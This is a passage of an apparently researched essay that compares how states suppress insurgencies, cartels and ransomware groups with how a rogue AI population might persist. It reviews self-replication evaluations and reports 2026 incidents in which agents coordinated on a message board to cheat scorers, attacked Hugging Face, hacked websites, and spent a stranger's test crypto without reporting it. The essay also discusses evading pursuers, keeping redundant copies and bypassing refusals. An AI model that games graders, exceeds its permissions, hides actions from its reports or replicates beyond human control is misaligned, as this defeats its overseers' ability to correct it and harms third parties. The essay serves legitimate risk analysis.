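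Rohlf also expected defenders to gain more than attackers, because they can use the same models to find and repair flaws first. This is plausible for a big cloud company, which has skilled staff and a lot to lose. Conficker is a counterexample for everyone else. The repair was available before the worm appeared, yet many owners still hadn't cleaned their machines six years later. But a neglected office computer rarely has eight modern GPUs. An AI that spread like a worm would find most unguarded machines too weak to run a large model, and would have to rely on a few stronger ones.

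## What happens when states arrest leaders, seize servers and close markets?

Security companies can remove a worm from a computer without knowing who wrote it, but police and armies fighting a human organisation usually go after its people, often starting with the leaders. Researchers call targeting leaders "decapitation", and they have argued for years about whether it works.

### Do groups collapse when they lose their leader?

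A government may catch a rebel leader when it is already winning, so the capture may have little to do with the group's later collapse. *Does Decapitation Work?* (Johnston, 2012) addresses this problem by comparing successful attempts with failed ones, because luck often decides the result. In 1916, infiltrators working for the American army poisoned the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa's coffee, but he reportedly drank at least half a cup and was only mildly ill. Of the 118 more recent attempts on insurgent leaders in Johnston's data, 46 succeeded. Successes and failures happened in countries with similar wealth, political systems and terrain, which suggests that chance played a large part.

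*Targeting Top Terrorists* (Price, 2012) estimated how losing a leader changed a terrorist group's risk of ending in any given year. A group in its first year was almost nine times as likely to end if it lost its leader. The effect was about half as large for a ten-year-old group and may have disappeared by year twenty.

The political scientist Jenna Jordan reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Jordan's *Can al-Qaida Survive Bin Ladin's Death?* (2011) reports that groups that had lost leaders were less likely to have collapsed than groups that never had. The table compares the three studies.

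| | Johnston | Price | Jordan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 118 attempts in 90 campaigns against insurgents, 1975–2003 | 207 terrorist groups, 1970–2008 | 298 incidents of leadership targeting, 1945–2004 |
| Comparison | Failed attempts | Groups that had not lost a leader | Groups that never lost a leader |
| Outcome | Whether the campaign ended, or the government won, that year | Yearly risk that the group ended | Whether the group had collapsed |
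| Result | Chance of ending up 27 percentage points; chance of government victory up 32 | Risk 3.6 to 6.7 times as high | 53% collapsed, against 70% of the others |

Jordan and Price disagree partly because they account for a group's age differently. A group that breaks up in its first year has had little chance to lose a leader, so Jordan's comparison groups probably include many that were never going to last. Price's method avoids much of this problem by comparing risks year by year.

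The result also depends on which groups are included. Price left out nearly all groups with fewer than four attacks or no killings, which removed many that would have faded away by themselves. Of the remaining groups, about 71% of those that lost a leader had ended by 2008, compared with 58% of the others. Even a crude comparison much like Jordan's therefore gives the opposite result in Price's data.

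Jordan had earlier tested whether a group collapsed within two years of losing its leader. Price thought this limit too strict, like judging chemotherapy by its first weeks. Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, replied that only about 30% of Price's groups ended within two years, and that a collapse ten years after a leader's loss may have another cause. Jordan also objected that Johnston's data cover only top leaders and stop in 2003, before many killings that failed to end a group. Jordan added that a comparison with failed attempts can't show how groups fare when nobody targets their leaders.

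Johnston's design gives the best evidence that removing a leader damages a group more than a failed attempt does. Jordan's findings suggest that the effect varies between groups. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) reports from Jordan's data that decapitation led to collapse in 54% of cases for groups with fewer than 25 members, but in 9% for groups with more than 10,000. Price found no effect of size, but both found that older groups were more likely to survive. In Jordan's data, no group aged 40 years or more collapsed after losing a leader.

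Price argues that removing a leader works only if the leader matters to the group and is hard to replace. Identical AI copies would be easy to replace, but a new coordinator might lack information that isn't in the weights, such as passwords, the keys to a wallet, or notes on which suppliers cheat. Pursuers could come closest to removing a leader by seizing the only machine that held this information. A careful population of copies would keep backups, but each extra copy of the wallet keys would give a thief or an investigator another chance to take the money.

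### Guzmán, Hamas and the Tamil Tigers

In September 1992 Peruvian police caught Abimael Guzmán, the founder of the Shining Path, in Lima. He was the movement's commander, its chief thinker and the object of a personality cult. A year later, from prison, he called for peace talks. Some followers obeyed, while others fought on under Óscar Ramírez Durand, whom the army caught in 1999. The movement never again threatened to take power.

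Johnston treats Guzmán's capture as a clear case of successful decapitation. According to Miller's (2023) review of Jordan's 2019 book *Leadership Decapitation*, Jordan attributes the Shining Path's decline more to its weak bureaucracy and loss of public support than to the capture. The group had murdered many of the peasants it claimed to represent, and villagers had formed armed patrols against it. The two explanations are fairly compatible, because a movement that depends so heavily on one man has usually failed to build an organisation that can replace him.

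Israel killed Hamas's founder, Ahmed Yassin, and his successor, Abdel Aziz al-Rantisi, within a month of each other in 2004. Two years later, Hamas won the Palestinian elections. Jordan's book counts 81 incidents in which Israel targeted Hamas leaders. It attributes the group's survival to a bureaucracy with clear lines of succession and to public support, earned partly by running schools and social services. The killings also caused outrage, which increased that support.

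Unlike Hamas, an AI population would have no schools or voters, but it would still resemble Hamas more than the Shining Path because it would not depend on one copy to do its thinking. Guzmán's appeal from prison suggests that investigators might also persuade a captured copy to stop and then to appeal to the others, though the other copies could suspect that someone had altered it and refuse to listen.

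The Tamil Tigers' defeat shows that a state can destroy even a very strong insurgency. They governed much of northern Sri Lanka and had their own navy and a few light aircraft. Their leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran, died in the last days of the war in May 2009, when the army had already won, so his death doesn't explain their defeat.

The Tamil Tigers had been losing people and supplies for years before their defeat in 2009. Their eastern commander, known as Karuna, broke away in 2004 with several thousand fighters and later helped the government. Foreign governments banned the Tigers and made it harder for them to raise money among Tamils abroad. From 2006 the Sri Lankan navy sank the ships that brought their weapons across the Indian Ocean, while the army recruited heavily. The government also accepted heavy civilian losses. A United Nations panel found credible estimates of up to 40,000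 civilian deaths in the final months of the war.

One case can't show which of these mattered most, but this one fits the view of a reviewer of Jordan's book at War on the Rocks, who thinks that cutting supply lines and outside support generally works better than killing leaders. For an AI population, the equivalents would be processors, electricity and payments. But an AI population would be harder to eliminate, because copies in several countries would have no reason to gather in one place. The Tigers defended territory, so the army could drive them onto a narrow strip of coast and surround them.

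### Why cartels survive their losses

A cartel's drug routes are still valuable after its leader is captured or killed, and people fight over them. Calderón and colleagues, in *La decapitación de las organizaciones delictivas y las dinámicas de la violencia* (2015), studied 18 leaders and 119 lieutenants whom the Mexican government captured or killed between December 2006 and 2010. They compared places where this happened early with places where it happened later, and with a weighted mix of municipalities that had no such captures or killings and whose murder record had been similar.

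In the six months after a leader was removed, murders of men aged 15 to 39, used as a sign of drug violence, rose by 31% to 37%. Other murders rose by about 34%. The estimates for the following six months were smaller and statistically unclear, and removing a lieutenant had no clear effect. The results for leaders come from few municipalities, only 13 in one of the two comparisons. Troops or rival gangs arriving at about the same time could also have caused some of the violence.

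Good Authority's *Taking out cartel leaders doesn't reduce drug flows or violence* gives four explanations from the same researchers for violence after a leader is removed. Would-be successors fight each other, rival cartels attack while the group is weak, junior members turn to local crime, and the group may strike back at the government. *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?*, a separate study of Mexican traffickers, argues that violence should fall at first because the group is weaker, but only temporarily, because groups then fragment. The two studies disagree about whether violence falls in the first months. Neither measures how long a cartel survives, and murders can rise when a group is falling apart.

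The Sinaloa cartel split after July 2024, when one of Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán's sons delivered his father's old partner, Ismael "El Mayo" Zambada, to American agents near El Paso. By September the sons' faction was at war with Zambada's, and the fighting killed well over a thousand people in its first year. Both factions kept trafficking drugs. *Reducing Cartel Violence* (2025) uses a mathematical model to estimate the long-run effects of such a split. In the model, membership settles about 14% lower, but killings rise so sharply that they almost cancel the benefit.

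The Jalisco cartel has held together better so far. Its founder, Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes, or El Mencho, died in a security operation on 22 February 2026. Six months later, *A seis meses de la muerte de "El Mencho"* (Sánchez, 2026) described power as concentrated in his stepson, Juan Carlos Valencia González. The American government had also named the stepson as leader, but Dittmar, Bonello and Asmann (2026), in *US Names El Mencho's Successor*, doubted that the cartel had settled the succession. In October, *¿Qué pasó con el CJNG tras la muerte de 'El Mencho'?* (Alcántara Contreras, 2026) reported an American finding that the cartel had avoided an internal split. *Jalisco Cartel New Generation (CJNG)* (InSight Crime, 2026) still described it as operating across Mexico.

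Eight months is too short to call the succession a success. Still, the contrast is what we would expect if betrayal does more lasting damage than a leader's death. Zambada's followers knew who had handed him over and could no longer work with those people. El Mencho's lieutenants had to replace him, but as far as outsiders know, none of them had betrayed him.

Cartels constantly lose ordinary members and survive by recruiting new ones. Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico*, estimated the size of 150 cartels from data on murders, disappearances and arrests. In their model, cartels gain members by recruitment and lose them to arrest, killings by rivals, and the quarrels and departures that come with size. The model estimates that total membership grew from 115,000 in 2012 to 175,000 in 2022. In 2021, it estimates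 that cartels recruited 19,300 people and lost 6,500 in fights with each other and 5,700 to arrest, for a net gain of about 7,000.

Prieto-Curiel and colleagues then projected membership and killings to 2027 under different policies:

| Policy | Change in members by 2027 | Change in weekly deaths by 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | +26% | +40% |
| Twice as many arrests | +6% | +8% |
| Half as much recruitment | −11% | −25% |

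Much of the difference between the two policies comes from the number of people each affects. At the 2021 rates, halving recruitment would keep about 9,650 people a year out of the cartels, while doubling arrests would remove only another 5,700. The model can't show which policy costs less or how a government would halve recruitment.

The study also says that the cartels would collapse without 350 to 370 recruits a week. That seems too high, because they recruited about that many a week in 2021, when they were growing and lost only about 235 members a week.

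Rojas (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law*, makes the more serious criticism that the model relies on guesses when it assumes that cartel members account for 10% of murders and disappearances and 5% of arrests. A cartel's size can't be worked out from its losses alone, because a cartel of 100,000 that recruits 1% a year replaces as many people as one of 50,000 that recruits 2%. Rojas also points out that a government could both cut recruitment and make more arrests, so neither is "the only way". The total of 175,000 is therefore shaky, but the central point, that arrests shrink an organisation only if they outpace its recruitment, doesn't depend on it.

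Prison is also often temporary. *Why Locking Up Cartel Members Does not Work* (2025) assumes in its model that every member rejoins the cartel after serving a sentence. This assumption is probably too pessimistic, but the resulting figures match the rate at which people in Mexico return to prison.

For AI copies, recruitment is copying, and one assumption of the cartel model matters a great deal here. The state arrests the same number of people each week however many members there are. Suppose that pursuers can likewise shut down at most *k* copies a week, and that each copy again starts *b* new ones. Leaving out other losses,

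*dn/dt = b × n − k*

The population stays level at *n = k / b*, but this balance is unstable. With invented values of ten shutdowns a week and 0.1 new copies per copy each week, the balance is at 100. A population of 90 gains nine copies a week, loses ten, and shrinks until none are left, while a population of 110 gains eleven, loses ten, and keeps growing. In the first section's example, losses per copy rose as the population grew, so it levelled off. Here the pursuers are already working at full capacity, so each copy is less likely to be shut down as the population grows.

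Doubling the number of shutdowns raises the level below which the pursuers win from 100 to 200. Halving the rate of copying does the same, and doing both raises it to 400, which is Rojas's point. Real pursuers would hire more people as the problem grew. But Mexico also had strong reasons to do so, and by these estimates it arrested only about 3% of cartel members in 2021.

### LockBit, Emotet and Conti

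In February 2024, police from several countries, led by Britain's National Crime Agency, took over the systems of LockBit, then the biggest ransomware group in the world. They seized 34 servers, but LockBit had new sites running within a week. The police did more lasting harm by using LockBit's records. Affiliates who logged in found a police message addressing them by username. In May the agency named the group's administrator as a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned him, so victims who paid LockBit risked breaking the law.

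The agency reported that LockBit's active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69 and that its monthly attacks in Britain had dropped by 73%. The agency had an interest in announcing a success, but Chainalysis also found that payments to LockBit fell by about 79% in the second half of 2024. In May 2025 an unknown hacker broke into LockBit's control panel and published its affiliates' passwords and its negotiations with victims. Khoroshev remained out of reach in Russia. By early 2026 LockBit was regularly listing victims again, though other groups had overtaken it.

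Emotet returned even after police had removed it thoroughly. The program infected computers through email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to those computers. In January 2021 police in eight countries took over its servers, and in April they used them to delete Emotet from the infected machines. Ukrainian police arrested two people who helped run the servers, but others still had the code and a reason to use it. In November, ten months after the takeover, a partner group called Trickbot began installing a new version on computers it had already infected. Emotet was active on and off until it faded in 2023.

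An AI population's stored weights would be like Emotet's code, because anyone who had kept them could restart the population. Emotet's return also suggests that a group's partners matter as much as its own machines. The comeback would have been slower if police had also disabled its partner Trickbot.

The ransomware group Conti broke up without a takedown. In February 2022 it announced its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and within days a Ukrainian with access to its systems began publishing tens of thousands of its internal messages. They showed how it recruited, what it paid and who did which job. Its support for Russia also made victims worry that paying would violate sanctions. Conti kept attacking for a while, including a campaign against the government of Costa Rica, and dropped its name in May. Its members moved to other groups, including Black Basta. In 2025 someone leaked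 Black Basta's messages, and that group soon stopped listing victims.

The leaks ended two brands, but many of the people carried on. Exposure therefore seems less powerful than it first appears, at least when the people exposed live in a country that won't arrest them. It does make their lives permanently harder, because anyone the police have named can't safely travel abroad, and new partners may not want to work with them.

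Operation Endgame applied the same methods to the suppliers of ransomware groups. In May 2024 police seized more than 100 servers used by "droppers", programs that break into a computer and then install other criminals' software. They also arrested four people and published the names and faces of suspects they couldn't reach. They later used a seized customer list to find and question people who had bought access through one dropper, Smokeloader. Police took down about 300 servers in a second round in May 2025 and more than 1,000 in another that November. Bumblebee, one of the first targets, was back within five months, and Danabot, a target in the second round, returned after six. The number of listed ransomware victims still rose by 30% in 2025, so Endgame hasn't yet reduced ransomware overall, though ransomware might have grown faster without it.

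Most of this would do little to an AI copy. It has no face to publicise and does not travel, and if police expose one of its accounts, it can open another, though it would lose the old account's reputation and any money on deposit. Its most identifiable feature is the way its model behaves, and a published description of that behaviour could help each new supplier recognise it.

Mistrust would also harm an AI population less than it harmed LockBit's network. LockBit's affiliates relied on it as a supplier, so when they stopped trusting it, they had to find another or earn nothing. Self-hosted AI copies that stopped trusting each other could still work alone, and might even survive longer that way.

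### Closed markets and attack-for-hire sites

Researchers can measure the effect of closing an online market unusually well, because sales listings and Bitcoin payments are partly public. *Do police crackdowns disrupt drug cryptomarkets?* (2017), by David Décary-Hétu and Luca Giommoni, found that trade recovered within one or two months of Operation Onymous, which closed several darknet drug markets in November 2014. *Collective dynamics of dark web marketplaces* (2020), by Abeer ElBahrawy and colleagues, examined 24 markets that closed suddenly, some because of police and some because their owners stole users' money. Users quickly moved to markets that were already open.

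In 2017 Dutch police tried to exploit users' habit of moving to another market when one closed. They secretly took control of a market called Hansa and ran it for nearly a month. When American authorities closed AlphaBay, the largest market, its users flocked to Hansa, where the police were collecting delivery addresses and passwords. *Lost in the Dream?* (2018), by Rolf van Wegberg and Thijmen Verburgh, tracked sellers who then moved to the next big market. It found that sellers from Hansa were unusually likely to change their names and encryption keys, which meant giving up the good reviews they had earned. The trade as a whole survived this operation too, but moving to another market now looked dangerous.

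An AI looking for a new supplier of compute could be caught the same way. Police could run a hosting company that accepts cryptocurrency and asks no questions, then close its rivals. A self-hosted agent that moved there would be putting its weights, keys and notes on a police computer. Unlike a human criminal, it couldn't keep part of its plans in its head.

Attack-for-hire sites, or "booters", let customers pay a small fee to flood a website with traffic until it stops working. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Ben Collier and colleagues at Cambridge measured five years of these attacks. Closing a single site reduced attacks only briefly. In 2016 a popular hackers' forum shut the section where booters advertised, and attacks fell worldwide for 13 weeks. The FBI closed 15 sites and charged several operators in December 2018, which cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

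A bigger campaign began in December 2022. Anh Vu and colleagues found in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) that over half the sites from the first round came back under new addresses, typically within a day, but with 80–90% less traffic. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%, but for no more than about six weeks. A second round in May 2023 had hardly any effect on attacks, although some operators left the business and customers became more nervous.

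From late 2017 to mid-2018, Britain's National Crime Agency tried a cheaper approach, paying for Google adverts that told people searching for booters (paid denial-of-service attack services) that the attacks were a crime. Collier and colleagues found that attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American ones continued to rise. This is only one comparison between two countries, but the result is plausible because many customers were teenagers who hadn't thought of themselves as criminals, and the adverts reached them before they got involved.

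A warning about prison might frighten the people an AI depends on, though it wouldn't frighten the AI. Someone who rents out a few GPUs, or lends a company name to a stranger for a monthly fee, has much in common with those teenagers. If police publicized a few prosecutions, many such people might ask who the customer is, and some would turn down the money. A Russian host that already ignores foreign police would probably keep accepting the money.

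## What capability would persistence take, and how close are AI systems?

The abilities a rogue AI population needs depend on how large it has to be. A forgotten file of weights survives without doing anything, while an operation with thousands of machines has to find money, suppliers and protection every month. Qu and colleagues rank agents by what they can do without help. Ranking populations by size makes them easier to compare with ransomware groups and cartels:

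- A remnant is a stored copy of the weights, or a handful of running copies on machines that nobody inspects. It has little or no income.
- A self-funding group pays its own bills. Twenty copies of Kimi K3 would cost between $3.2 million and $4.2 million a year in rent.
- A large criminal operation earns at least as much as the ransomware group Akira, about $40 million a year, which would keep roughly 200 copies running.
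- A rival to AI companies trains its own leading models. Renting 200,000 chips, the number in xAI's cluster, would cost about $4 billion a year at the largest cloud companies' prices.

The boundaries are arbitrary, but the four ingredients become necessary at different sizes.

| | Remnant | Self-funding group | Large criminal operation | Rival to AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe haven | A disk, or one neglected machine | A few hosts that ask no questions | Hosts in several countries, and probably a government that looks away | A state's protection |
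| Income and laundering | None while stored | Regular payments in a form suppliers accept | Tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly laundered | Billions of dollars a year |
| Corruption | None | Perhaps one accomplice with a company | Insiders at suppliers and warnings of raids | Officials who protect whole data centres |
| Redundancy | A second file | About ten separate cells | Cells with different models, accounts and launderers | Enough capacity to lose a data centre |

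Most of the practical skills come in between the remnant and the self-funding group, which has to earn, pay, move and repair itself without a break. Growing from there into a large criminal operation depends more on dealing with people. Human organisations give each of these jobs to specialists:

| | Who does the job in a human organisation | Skill and length of the work | How reliably it must succeed | What an AI would have to do |
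|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe haven | Leaders who deal with the host, and technicians who rent servers | Renting takes days, but keeping a host's goodwill takes years | One betrayal can cost everything at that site | Find hosts, watch for signs of trouble and move in time |
| Income and laundering | Affiliates, traffickers and professional launderers | Skilled work lasting weeks or months | Most crimes can fail, but the rent is due every month | Earn or steal, then pay without exposing its other accounts |
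| Corruption | Fixers and trusted go-betweens | Mostly social skill, over months or years | One person who reports an offer can start an investigation | Win over strangers through a screen |
| Redundancy | Recruiters, trainers and middle managers | Training a replacement takes months | Many replacements can fail if enough succeed | Set up working copies elsewhere and keep their secrets apart |

### How many mistakes can a population afford?

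An AI that works alone for a year has many chances to make a fatal mistake, such as missing a payment or trusting the wrong supplier. If each copy had a 1% chance of making one each day, only about 3% of copies would last the year (0.99 to the 365th power). At 0.1% a day, about 69% would. Early models made mistakes of this kind in the shopkeeping tests.

A population of AI copies can persist even if each copy is much less reliable than a single agent would need to be. Even if each copy has a 1% chance of being lost each day, it has an average of 100 days to start its replacement.

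Mistakes that expose other copies are more serious. If ten cells each have a 0.1% chance per week of exposing the whole network, perhaps by leaking a shared password, the chance that at least one does so within a year is about 41%. An agent therefore has to be extremely reliable at keeping secrets, even if it is only mediocre at finding customers, and we can learn little about that reliability from success rates on single tasks.

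### Tests of the separate skills

Researchers began by testing the individual skills persistence would require, because releasing an agent to see how long it lasted would be irresponsible. In 2023 METR gave four simple agents twelve tasks related to replication, and they completed only the easiest.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a larger set of tests in April 2025. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides replication into obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, setting up copies on other computers, and staying on those computers for long periods. It tested five leading models on 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the families, and in nine of them on the hardest versions of the tasks.

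That is a generous standard, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of single tries will meet it. It is reasonable for testing whether a model can do something at all, but an agent that needs ten tries to open an account may not get that many. The models could rent computers from cloud companies and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up agents that would keep running.

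Models improved quickly on these tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and compute in simplified settings, and worst at setting up copies and keeping access to the machines. AISI had not seen a model spontaneously try to replicate.

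The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, though they were getting better at working on their own. In published tests, the main remaining gaps were passing identity checks and operating unattended for long periods.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) looked at AI agents working inside four leading AI companies between 16 February and 16 March. METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust. It expected that to change substantially within months.

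METR had unusual access, including to the models' private reasoning, but the companies kept some control. Each could withdraw without public notice and remove confidential information about itself from the published version. The assessment also concerned agents that would be hiding on an employer's computers, so it is good evidence about whether they could avoid detection there, but much weaker evidence about whether they could pay to run somewhere else.

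### Why failing a part proves more than passing every part

Suppose an agent must do four things and succeeds at each 60% of the time. If the results are independent, it succeeds at all four only 13% of the time. If it can't do one of them at all, it always fails. A clear failure at something indispensable can therefore show that an agent can't do the whole task, but passing every part doesn't show that it can. The AI Security Institute makes the same point about RepliBench, and does not claim that a model that passed every component could replicate from start to finish.

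Component tests also leave out problems that a rogue agent would face in practice. Each test starts afresh, but a rogue agent would have to deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions. If it opened an account carelessly in March, the provider might close the account in June, after the agent had come to depend on it. And the tests don't include anyone trying to find the agent.

RepliBench's models struggled with identity checks, but even a clear failure on these wouldn't rule out persistence, because an agent that breaks into computers or has a human accomplice doesn't have to pass them. One participant in the 2024 thread pointed out that replication with human help would become feasible before replication without it.

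Researchers may also have failed to get the best performance out of a model. Earlier evaluations had found that models small enough for a single GPU were too weak to pose much danger through hacking or self-replication. Guan and colleagues divided the work of one of these models into stages and gave it organised notes and technical reference material. It could then run the computer worm described earlier. The model had been limited partly by the tools around it, which anyone can improve without any further training.

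*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies on how well they measured what they claimed to measure and how far their results would carry over to the real world. It rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because its only two studies on the subject pointed in opposite directions. None of the 19 scored highly on real-world relevance. Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible research on the most dangerous abilities may never do so, which means the lack of high-scoring studies doesn't show that models lack those abilities. The review appeared in October 2026 but covers systems only up to mid-2025, before the most striking results.

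### Tests of the whole copying process

In earlier experiments, models copied themselves onto machines they already had permission to use. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) instead told agents to break into a target computer, install a working copy of a model there and check that it responded. They did more than 1,000 runs, and each target had one easily exploited flaw and no defences.

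The open model Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 of the 47 runs in which it didn't refuse, or 19%. It gained full control of the target in 30 of those runs, and in 15 of the 30 it started a second agent to do the copying. The weights were copied in nine of those 15 runs, and the new copy ran in all nine. Most attempts failed even though the model completed each stage at least half the time it got there.

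The success rate can also rise suddenly when a model improves at its weakest stage. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, copied the weights in 32 of 37 runs but produced a working replica in only six. Opus 4.6, released three months later, produced a working replica in 29 of 36 runs, or 81%. These models can't copy their own weights, which Anthropic keeps private, so they installed the Qwen model. The result measures the agent's skill at installing a model, and the copy would be a different and probably weaker AI than the agent.

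In a separate demonstration, Air and colleagues started a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-27B, on a machine in Canada with a single instruction. It broke into a machine in the United States and set up a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. Each copy ran on one GPU.

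All these agents had instructions to replicate, but many refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time at the first target and 78% at the third. A population descended from such a model might lose some copies because they refused to continue. Refusals are poor protection, though, because Air and colleagues note that rewording the instructions could bypass them and further training can remove them.

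The researchers also told the agents which computer to attack, so they didn't test whether the agents could find machines that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable GPUs. They think finding such machines is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

Guan and colleagues came closer to testing the search. Their worm had to explore a network of 33 computers by itself, although all 33 had security flaws. In 15 seven-day runs, it copied itself to an average of 20 machines per run. The longest line of descent reached seven generations, so copies of copies could still spread. Copies on machines without a GPU ran their AI inference on infected machines that had one. At the start, the worm relied on GPUs outside the network, which the researchers treated as previously infected machines.

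Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, multiplied the worm's success rates at finding a flaw, exploiting it and copying itself (about 80%, 53% and 88%) and got an overall rate of about 37%. The worm still reached about 62% of the machines because its copies could try again. Repeated attempts can make up for much of an attacker's lack of skill when failure goes unpunished.

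The missing punishment makes these results hard to apply to the real world. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt produces a new copy, and *c* the chance that it leads a defender to find and stop the copy that made it. A copy makes on average 1/*c* attempts before someone stops it, so it leaves this many successors:

*p / c*

The population grows if *p* is larger than *c*, as long as suitable targets remain. To make it shrink, defenders would have to catch the attacker in more than 19 of every 100 attempts with Qwen3.5-122B's 19%, and more than 81 with Opus 4.6's 81%. The tests give useful values of *p* for easy targets, but they had no defenders, so they don't measure *c*.

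Air and colleagues report that copying takes 30 to 60 minutes, while a typical company takes ten days to detect an intruder. At an hour per attempt, a copy could make 240 attempts in that time. Even a 6% success rate would give it about 14 successors, if it could find enough vulnerable machines with GPUs. But a large model running at full power might attract attention much sooner than an ordinary intruder.

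### Could it do without data-centre machines?

The newest test used much cheaper hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported experiments at Anthropic on 12 October. A model with nine billion parameters could get an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. They think small models may be only months away from spreading across internet-connected devices such as TV boxes and smart ovens.

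According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. The model ran, but very slowly. *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) gives the speed as 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. At that rate, the boxes would take about a month to write the million tokens that the moderately busy agent in the hardware section writes in a day.

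Zhou and Freeman tested whether AI models could copy themselves onto eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open model, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but couldn't combine them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect one to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. When small models left notes advising later copies, the success rate for setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

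Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiment involved no hacking and no self-replication. The researchers' software launched the agents with instructions to spread and left the target machines accessible without a password. The model directing the copying also ran on a separate server, because the imitation devices were too small for it. Zhou and Freeman disclosed the server and described their results as an upper limit on what would happen with real devices.

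Kurtzer is right that nobody has shown a small model spreading by itself through household devices. But the experiments weaken one reason to expect that defenders would suppress a rogue AI. Air and colleagues thought the need for GPUs sharply limited the number of possible targets, and TV boxes are far more numerous than machines with GPUs and worse protected. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double only every few days. At three days per doubling, one infected device would become a million after twenty doublings, or two months. Defenders would have time to respond, but, as with Conficker, they would depend on owners who rarely clean their devices.

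A population of this kind could also do very little. It might survive for years as a remnant that causes some trouble, but it might produce only a few sentences an hour on each group of machines beyond what it needed to keep itself running.

### What agents did outside the tests in 2026

The best-documented case of AI agents organising themselves comes from OpenAI in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found in about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises to solve in separate closed environments. One agent decided it couldn't solve its exercise honestly and set up a message board that others could read. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted there.

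Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the board to help each other cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that grew out of the cheating. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

Nobody had appointed a leader, but within a week the agents were cooperating more than most groups of human strangers do. The first agent passed its work to one with a larger budget, which directed a good part of the research into cheating. A third found a way to get at Hugging Face's data, and hundreds of others were using that method within hours. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs so that the rest could learn from the result.

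The agents had advantages that a scattered rogue population might lack. Most ran on the same model and had similar exercises to complete, so they had little to disagree about. They could also all reach the same board, which let a good idea spread quickly. But the board was a single point of contact, and it left investigators a written record.

The incident is therefore strong evidence that agents can divide up work and coordinate an attack without a human organiser, but very weak evidence that they could support themselves. OpenAI had started every agent and was paying for the processors. The agents didn't have to earn money, find someone to host them or replace a lost machine. They were working towards good scores, and the ones that ended their own runs to help the group were not trying to survive.

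OpenAI's slowness to stop the agents is more worrying. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and that its own systems remained compromised after 13 July. METR had judged in the spring that agents could start small rogue deployments but not highly robust ones. The July agents were numerous, and they remained active beyond the period the investigation covered, on computers one company owned.

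Outside investigators found more activity by OpenAI agents that autumn. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reports that the security company Asymmetric Security traced visits to 55 websites between March and 20 September. Most of the data the agents sought was public, but they also tried to create accounts and find exposed configuration files. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, describes further intrusions into Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico, and a possible attack on a cryptocurrency exchange in September.

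A few incidents involved cryptocurrency. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*, describes a model that had no funds for a coding task, so it spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report. Developers use test coins to try out programs, and the coins normally have no market value. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* cites a December 2025 study in which an experimental agent linked to Alibaba mined cryptocurrency without permission.

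Both agents took something they could use as money, or make money from, without anyone telling them to. But the first was finishing a task for its user, and the second was using someone else's processors. Neither is known to have paid for its own survival. The incidents make it much harder to argue that AI agents would never break into a computer or take a stranger's funds unprompted. They provide less evidence about whether an agent could keep a business running for a year while people were looking for it.

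### Which sizes are within reach?

A stored remnant can persist without any capability, since thousands of people already hold copies of open models. A running remnant also looks feasible, at least if a person starts it. One defender of the 2024 post worried mainly about someone launching an agent whose only goal was to copy itself. The chain across three continents is close to that, but the researchers had prepared the victims.

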